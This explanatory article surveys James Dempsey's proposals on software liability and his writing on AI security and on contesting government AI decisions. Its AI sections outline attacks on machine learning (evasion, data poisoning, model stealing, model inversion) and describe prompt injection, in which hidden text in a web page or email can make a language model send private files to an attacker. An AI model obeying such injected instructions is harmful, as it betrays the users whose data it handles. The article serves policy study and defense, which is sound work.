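In one of Lipner's examples of a design error, a program checks a user's permission before it opens any stored item, except for one unusual type that the designers forgot. To find the gap, someone would have to list everything the system can do and imagine how to abuse it, and even a skilled team might miss it. Once an attacker has found it, the alternative design looks trivial because it needs only one more check, and a jury could easily call the missing check a defect. Without the safe harbor, a careful developer might be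 held liable for a mistake that seems obvious only in hindsight.

| | SQL injection | The forgotten permission check |
|---|---|---|
| On the floor? | Very likely | No |
| What the customer must prove | The flaw, the attack and the loss | The same, and that a reasonable alternative design made the product unreasonably dangerous |
| Would good development practices protect the maker? | No | Yes |

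The safe harbor is the weakest part of the plan because it needs a standard that nobody has written. Dempsey concedes that the NIST framework is too vague to serve as one. He would like CISA to make it more specific, or the software profession to write its own version for a government body to approve.

Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, gives reasons to doubt that either could. NIST tried to standardize software in the 1970s and 1980s. It worked for years on rules for the programming language COBOL while programmers moved to C, and its guidance on testing essentially told each vendor to write its own test plan. Choi concludes that experts do not agree on what good software development is, and that another agency would have the same trouble.

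A more detailed standard would not necessarily help. Dempsey praised the 168-page 2011 edition of Microsoft's guide as an example of how specific a standard should be. Lipner, who created the guide, replies that its detail made it obsolete. For example, it lists 32 errors that a particular 2008 tool could report, which is of little use to a company with different tools or a different programming language. Lipner also predicts that after any serious breach, customers would sue and argue that the flaw itself proved the developer had fallen short, and the company would spend its security budget on lawyers.

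Choi's history gives more support to the floor, since NIST did succeed with narrow standards, above all for encryption. A rule against pasting user input into database commands is similarly narrow, unlike a general definition of careful development. The law professors Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky had suggested a more modest safe harbor in Lawfare. It would protect only product features that followed the approved practices, so each rule could be narrow.

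### Who could sue, and for how much

Dempsey would allow a suit only when an attacker has exploited a flaw and caused a loss. Some members of his working group wanted liability for any flaw at all. He feared that people would then search software for errors to sue over, as some firms do with patents. He called the limit "sort of a big give to industry." Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, has a similar worry about liability in general. He told SC Media, in *Software liability*, that he did not want a system people would exploit "for financial reasons."

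Micah Musser, who had written a paper with Dempsey on attacks against AI systems, criticizes limiting liability to security flaws. He compares two disasters that each cost about $10 billion. In 2017, Russian state hackers hid the NotPetya malware in accounting software from a small Ukrainian company, Linkos. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike shut down computers around the world by sending out a faulty update, with no attacker involved. Commentators mostly agree that CrowdStrike had cut corners and that Linkos could hardly have stopped such an attack. Yet Musser writes that nearly all current proposals would allow Linkos to be held liable but not CrowdStrike.

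Dempsey's safe harbor might protect Linkos from liability if it had followed good practices, but CrowdStrike would still owe nothing. He had chosen to cover only "especially consequential" flaws, and CrowdStrike's was as consequential as any. Musser also fears that makers would rush out badly tested patches for minor security flaws, since they would be liable for the flaws but not for any damage the patches caused.

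His other objection concerns the size of the damages. Musser (2025) observes in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* that every customer runs the same code, so one flaw can hit all of them on the same day. The losses then spread to those customers' own customers. Because a few companies dominate many software markets, a judgment that bankrupted one of them could leave users less secure.

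In 2020 a commission created by Congress proposed capping damages at 15 percent of the software maker's annual revenue. If the cap applied to each lawsuit separately and 425 large companies each won the full amount, the maker would owe 6,375 percent of its revenue. If one cap covered all the lawsuits together, the first company to win could take everything, so every victim would hurry to sue. Musser suggests letting the maker combine the lawsuits into a single compulsory class action, in which a judge divides a limited fund among all the victims.

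This is a serious problem for Dempsey because he relies on the safe harbor to limit liability, and the safe harbor does not cover the floor. A maker with one SQL injection flaw in a popular product could owe money to thousands of companies at once. Musser would also restrict lawsuits to people with a contract, or something close to one, with the developer. Dempsey could accept that restriction without giving up much, because he had mostly business customers in mind. It would prevent remote victims from suing but would not reduce the number of direct customers who could sue.

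### The case to the Trump administration

In February 2025 Dempsey admitted that Biden's call for software liability looked dead. He still favored a liability law, but he now proposed steps that needed no new legislation and argued for them in terms that Trump's supporters might accept.

The United States was spending $5 billion to remove Chinese equipment from its telephone networks. The Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had got into those networks anyway, apparently through weaknesses in Western products and American companies' practices. Dempsey also argued that bad software wasted government money and that its makers had stopped innovating in security. Of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, 21 had been on the 2023 list, and 15 had appeared every year from 2019 to 2023. SQL injection ranked third in 2024.

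Those figures show that developers keep making the same kinds of mistake, but not whether the mistakes have become less common, because a ranking would look the same if every kind had become rarer at the same rate.

Dempsey wanted the government to start with the software it buys. Biden had required suppliers to attest that they followed certain development practices, some of them only "to the extent practicable". Dempsey would have them attest that the product itself puts no user input into database commands, has no default passwords or known exploited vulnerabilities, and keeps evidence of intrusions as a standard feature. A supplier that lied to the government could face penalties under the False Claims Act, and he thinks it could not use a disclaimer to avoid them. The removal of Chinese equipment had begun the same way, with a rule about what the Defense Department could buy.

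Lipner also prefers government purchasing to lawsuits, but he would keep the focus on process. He would make suppliers publish their development practices in detail and have the government audit a few of them.

For critical infrastructure, Dempsey proposed changing the directives for gas pipelines and railroads. After a transition that could be long, the new rules would bar operators from buying new products that lacked the available protections against whole classes of flaws. He also asked the regulators of telephone companies and the power grid to examine the software those industries depend on.

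In June 2025 Trump eased federal purchasing requirements by revoking much of Biden's last cybersecurity order. The White House called the order's software requirements "unproven and burdensome". That November Musser wrote that the administration had shown no particular interest in software liability, and that its position would probably not be tested until another major attack on the government. Congress had not acted either, so the United States entered 2026 without a software liability law. A business that loses money to a well-known software flaw usually has to bear the loss itself.

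## What has he written about the risks of AI?

While he worked on software liability, Dempsey also wrote about two risks of AI. The first is that attackers can manipulate AI systems, much as they exploit flaws in other software. The second is that government agencies will use AI to make decisions about people without giving them a real way to challenge those decisions. He published on the first from 2021 to 2023 and on the second in 2024, often with co-authors. CISAC's list of his publications, which runs to August 2025, has no title on AI after June 2024.

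### AI systems as software that can be attacked

In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (November 2021), Dempsey and Grotto argued that AI models are software and that existing procedures for handling security flaws should cover them. They focused mainly on machine learning (the "ML" of the title), in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

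One of their cases was an antivirus program that used machine learning to score files as harmful or harmless. It had learned to treat the contents of a popular video game as harmless. When researchers added strings of text from the game to malicious files, the program let the files through. Unlike an SQL injection flaw, this weakness lay in what the program had learned, so there was no faulty line of code to correct.

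The paper describes five kinds of attack on machine learning:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misreads it | Natural-looking makeup fooled facial recognition |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data from which the model learns | Microsoft's chatbot Tay began sending racist tweets within hours of its launch |
| Model stealing | Queries a model until it is possible to build a copy | The attacker can use the copy to design attacks on the original |
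| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model | Private images or records may leak |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Researchers did this to models built with Amazon's and Google's services |

Dempsey and Grotto concluded that AI flaws already fit within cybersecurity policy. Security specialists aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Model inversion breaches confidentiality, while poisoning and evasion damage integrity. An operator who can no longer trust a system may have to take it offline, making it unavailable. Dempsey and Grotto still wanted agencies to mention AI by name, because organizations were overlooking the problem. In a Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 organizations lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities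 of Artificial Intelligence*, Dempsey (2021) called this a dilemma, because AI should need no special mention, but without one "many may not realize that it is included."

The usual procedure for handling software flaws does not fit AI perfectly. A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software reports it privately to the maker and waits to publish until the maker has had a chance to fix it. Waiting makes sense only if a fix is possible, and for many AI flaws nobody knew of one. For example, after researchers proposed a defense called defensive distillation, others devised three attacks that beat it every time. An attack developed on one model may also work on many others, so there may be no single maker to notify.

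For these reasons, Dempsey and his co-author expected organizations to concentrate on limiting the damage from attacks, and sometimes to withdraw a model or never deploy it. They were reluctant to rule out machine learning for every use where safety is at stake, but they wanted anyone assessing the risk to start by expecting the model to be vulnerable.

That advice somewhat weakens their case for starting with disclosure. If operators should already assume their models are vulnerable, another report of a flaw may not change much. Reports are more useful when they show that an attack works on a particular product in real conditions, as the antivirus case did. The authors called disclosure "no silver bullet" and wanted it used alongside secure development and testing.

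Most of their recommendations were for federal agencies. In 2020 CISA had ordered agencies to set up a way for outside researchers to report flaws, and Dempsey and Grotto asked CISA to clarify that the order covered AI. They also wanted the list of components that comes with a software product to name any ready-made AI models inside it, since the product may inherit the models' weaknesses. They argued that NIST should treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks unless someone showed otherwise.

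Dempsey and his coauthors acknowledged that openness can also help attackers. A buyer who knows what data a model was trained on can judge it better, but an attacker can use the same information to poison the data. Limiting how often outsiders can query a model makes it harder to steal but also harder to test for bias.

Dempsey and Grotto left out failures that occur without an attacker, calling them "a separate question" and referring readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents caused by poorly designed AI systems. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) takes a broader approach, with a dedicated process for any unexpected behavior outside a model's intended purpose. The process includes a way to decide which reports are valid. That would help when people disagree about whether an AI system has a flaw, a common problem that Dempsey's approach leaves open.

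### The 2023 report on adversarial machine learning

In July 2022 Dempsey helped organize a workshop on these questions for Stanford and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, April 2023), made eleven recommendations that most participants supported. Its seventeen authors included people from Microsoft, NVIDIA, DeepMind and CISA. They warned that individual authors did not necessarily endorse every recommendation, so the report is weaker evidence of Dempsey's own views than his paper with Grotto.

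The group identified four differences between AI flaws and ordinary software flaws:

1. AI flaws arise from the interaction between the training data and the training method. Developers often cannot predict them before they train the model, and they cannot test every possible input afterwards.
2. A repair may require retraining the model, which can be expensive and can make it worse at its normal work. Sometimes no repair is possible.
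3. A flaw may exist in only some versions of a model. Companies may retrain it constantly on new data or adapt it separately for many devices, so an attack or a defense that works on one version may fail on another.
4. It is often unclear what counts as a flaw. Sunglasses can defeat facial recognition, but someone who wears them is not necessarily attacking anything.

The participants nevertheless saw no need for separate AI procedures. They thought the existing ones were broad enough to cover many AI flaws, as long as security staff got help from people who understood machine learning.

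They took a similar view of the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already treated careless protection of customers' data as an unfair business practice, although its authority to do so was uncertain. It could also accuse a company of deception for advertising a model with foreseeable flaws as robust. Negligence, contract and product liability law also applied to AI, but courts almost never reached a clear ruling because of the disclaimers and the economic loss rule that protect other software makers.

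Criminal law was less certain. Much of the main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on whether someone has entered a computer without authorization, and a person who fools a model with a doctored image may not have done so. Another part of the act prohibits damage to a computer and defines damage broadly, so it might apply. Musser and colleagues advised Congress not to amend the act, because a new crime of "AI hacking" could easily cover too much. Good-faith security researchers had already worried for years about the existing act.

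The workshop also declined to call for a law on liability for AI flaws because people did not yet understand the existing law well enough. Dempsey's own proposal for software liability, published nine months later, would probably cover few of the flaws in the report. A model's tendency to misread altered images is too hard to define and prevent to be included in his proposed minimum standard for software. Beyond that minimum, a customer could seldom point to a reasonable alternative design, because nobody has a reliable defense.

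Other recommendations aimed to improve understanding of the threat. Companies had no trusted forum for sharing information about attacks, and many security teams lacked the expertise to detect them. By some counts, less than 1 percent of academic AI research dealt with attacks on models. Much of that work assumed that an attacker could change individual pixels in an image, which may be unrealistic outside a laboratory. The group wanted more public funding for AI security and closer cooperation between machine learning researchers and security practitioners.

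Some of this is now federal policy. Trump's June 2025 order, which revoked many of Biden's software requirements, also gave the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence until November 2025 to bring AI flaws into their existing procedures for managing vulnerabilities. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for a center where organizations could share information about threats to AI. Both steps match what Dempsey and his co-authors wanted, though he and Grotto had acknowledged in 2021 that others made the argument before them.

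In a 2025 sample of open-source projects, almost half of the AI flaws with a severity rating remained unfixed after disclosure, while developers had fixed nearly all the flaws in other software.

### Language models

In April 2023, Dempsey turned to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. He warned in *Generative AI* (Dempsey, 2023) that they were particularly vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone gives the model text that overrides its original instructions. The text can be hidden in a web page or an email that a user asks the model to summarize. He also warned that companies might retain and leak what users typed, or train new models on it inappropriately.

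NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, commissioned the paper. Its announcement, *New Paper Explains Security & Privacy Risks of Large Language Models*, presents responsible industry standards as a way to keep the public's trust and avoid regulation that would stifle innovation. NetChoice had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the paper also examined what the announcement called serious missteps in Microsoft's release of a product built on ChatGPT.

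The same month, amid urgent public warnings about GPT-4, Dempsey wrote in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI* (2023) that AI's vulnerability to attack "is not futuristic" and that people could take reasonable measures immediately.

His warning about prompt injection has held up well. The image attacks that feature heavily in the 2021 paper are still possible, but prompt injection has become more pressing because language models now read email, browse the web and act for their users. A hidden instruction that once produced a strange answer can now make a model send someone's private files to an attacker.

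Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but it is harder to prevent. A database can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text, and developers have no fully reliable way to make it keep them apart. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection might never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. Developers can still limit the damage by restricting what a model can do, the kind of response Dempsey and Grotto expected in 2021.

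### Government decisions and the right to challenge them

The participants in the 2022 workshop also thought that people should generally know when an AI model helps to decide whether they get housing, credit or medical care. In 2024 Dempsey considered what people can do about such decisions when the government makes them. He worked with Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity at Tufts University, Ece Kamar of Microsoft and Steven Bellovin of Columbia University. In January Bellovin, Dempsey and colleagues held a two-day workshop for officials, technologists, litigators and advocates. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI three months earlier, and the organizers wanted to turn its general aims into instructions that agencies could follow.

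Their subject was contestability, the ability of a person affected by an automated decision to understand it, challenge it and have it corrected. The person needs both an explanation and a procedure they can actually use. The Constitution requires this for many government decisions, because the Due Process Clause entitles people to know why the government is taking something from them and to respond.

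*Challenging the Machine* (2024), the workshop report, discusses the Idaho case *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state's Medicaid program used a formula to set a yearly care budget for each adult with a developmental disability. In 2011 many of these budgets fell, and the state did not explain why in its letters. When families asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. They sued, and a court made the state disclose the formula. Experts then found serious errors in the data and statistics behind it. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process.

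The Idaho case involved a simple formula rather than advanced AI. Experts could check the formula once they saw it, but the families had to sue to have it disclosed. With a complex machine learning model, disclosure alone might not have revealed the mistake.

The report makes seventeen recommendations for the development, purchase and use of these systems. Landau and Dempsey (2024), in a *Lawfare* article also called *Challenging the Machine*, drew out its main lessons for agencies:

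- Design the system from the start so that people can understand and challenge its decisions, and consider how it will work for someone who is ill, disabled or short of money.
- Apply the same requirements to systems that only advise an official.
- Choose techniques that people can understand, and insist that contractors do so too.
- Employ technical experts inside the agency as well as relying on the contractor's.

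The second point matters because the organizers knew of no federal agency that let a machine make final decisions about individuals. Landau and Dempsey give the example of a loan officer whose program approves only applicants with a credit score above 580. If an automated system gives someone a score of exactly 580, the officer turns the application down. The officer makes the final decision, but the system has determined the outcome. A rule that covered only fully automated decisions would not protect this applicant.

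Their third recommendation rests on a more debatable claim. Experts at the workshop agreed that a system can use the most advanced technology and still be understandable. In 2021 Dempsey and Grotto had written that machine learning can be so opaque that even its developers cannot explain the results. The two statements are compatible if agencies can choose a more transparent technique for the same job. That is plausible for a formula that calculates a care budget, but much harder for a large language model, whose explanation of an answer may not reflect how it produced that answer.

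At first, federal policy moved in the direction the organizers wanted. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies operate, issued rules for their use of AI. Landau and Dempsey were pleased that the rules included several of the workshop's ideas, though they noted that OMB had probably heard the same ideas from others. Several departments then issued their own guidance, which covered state benefit programs, food assistance, hiring by federal contractors and tenant screening. Landau and Dempsey still thought that contestability would need more work and that someone should check how agencies carried out the guidance.

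President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and OMB replaced its rules in April 2025. The new memo directs agencies to promote the use of AI but keeps some protections for "high-impact" uses, which include decisions about access to government benefits. Agencies must test and monitor these systems and give people access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memo drops the earlier requirements to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them opt out.

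The loss of notice is a serious obstacle to contesting decisions. People who do not know that a model produced the figure in their letter are unlikely to ask how it works or suspect that it is wrong. They can still go to court, because the Constitution requires due process regardless of OMB's memo, but the Idaho families spent four years there before the judge ruled against the formula.
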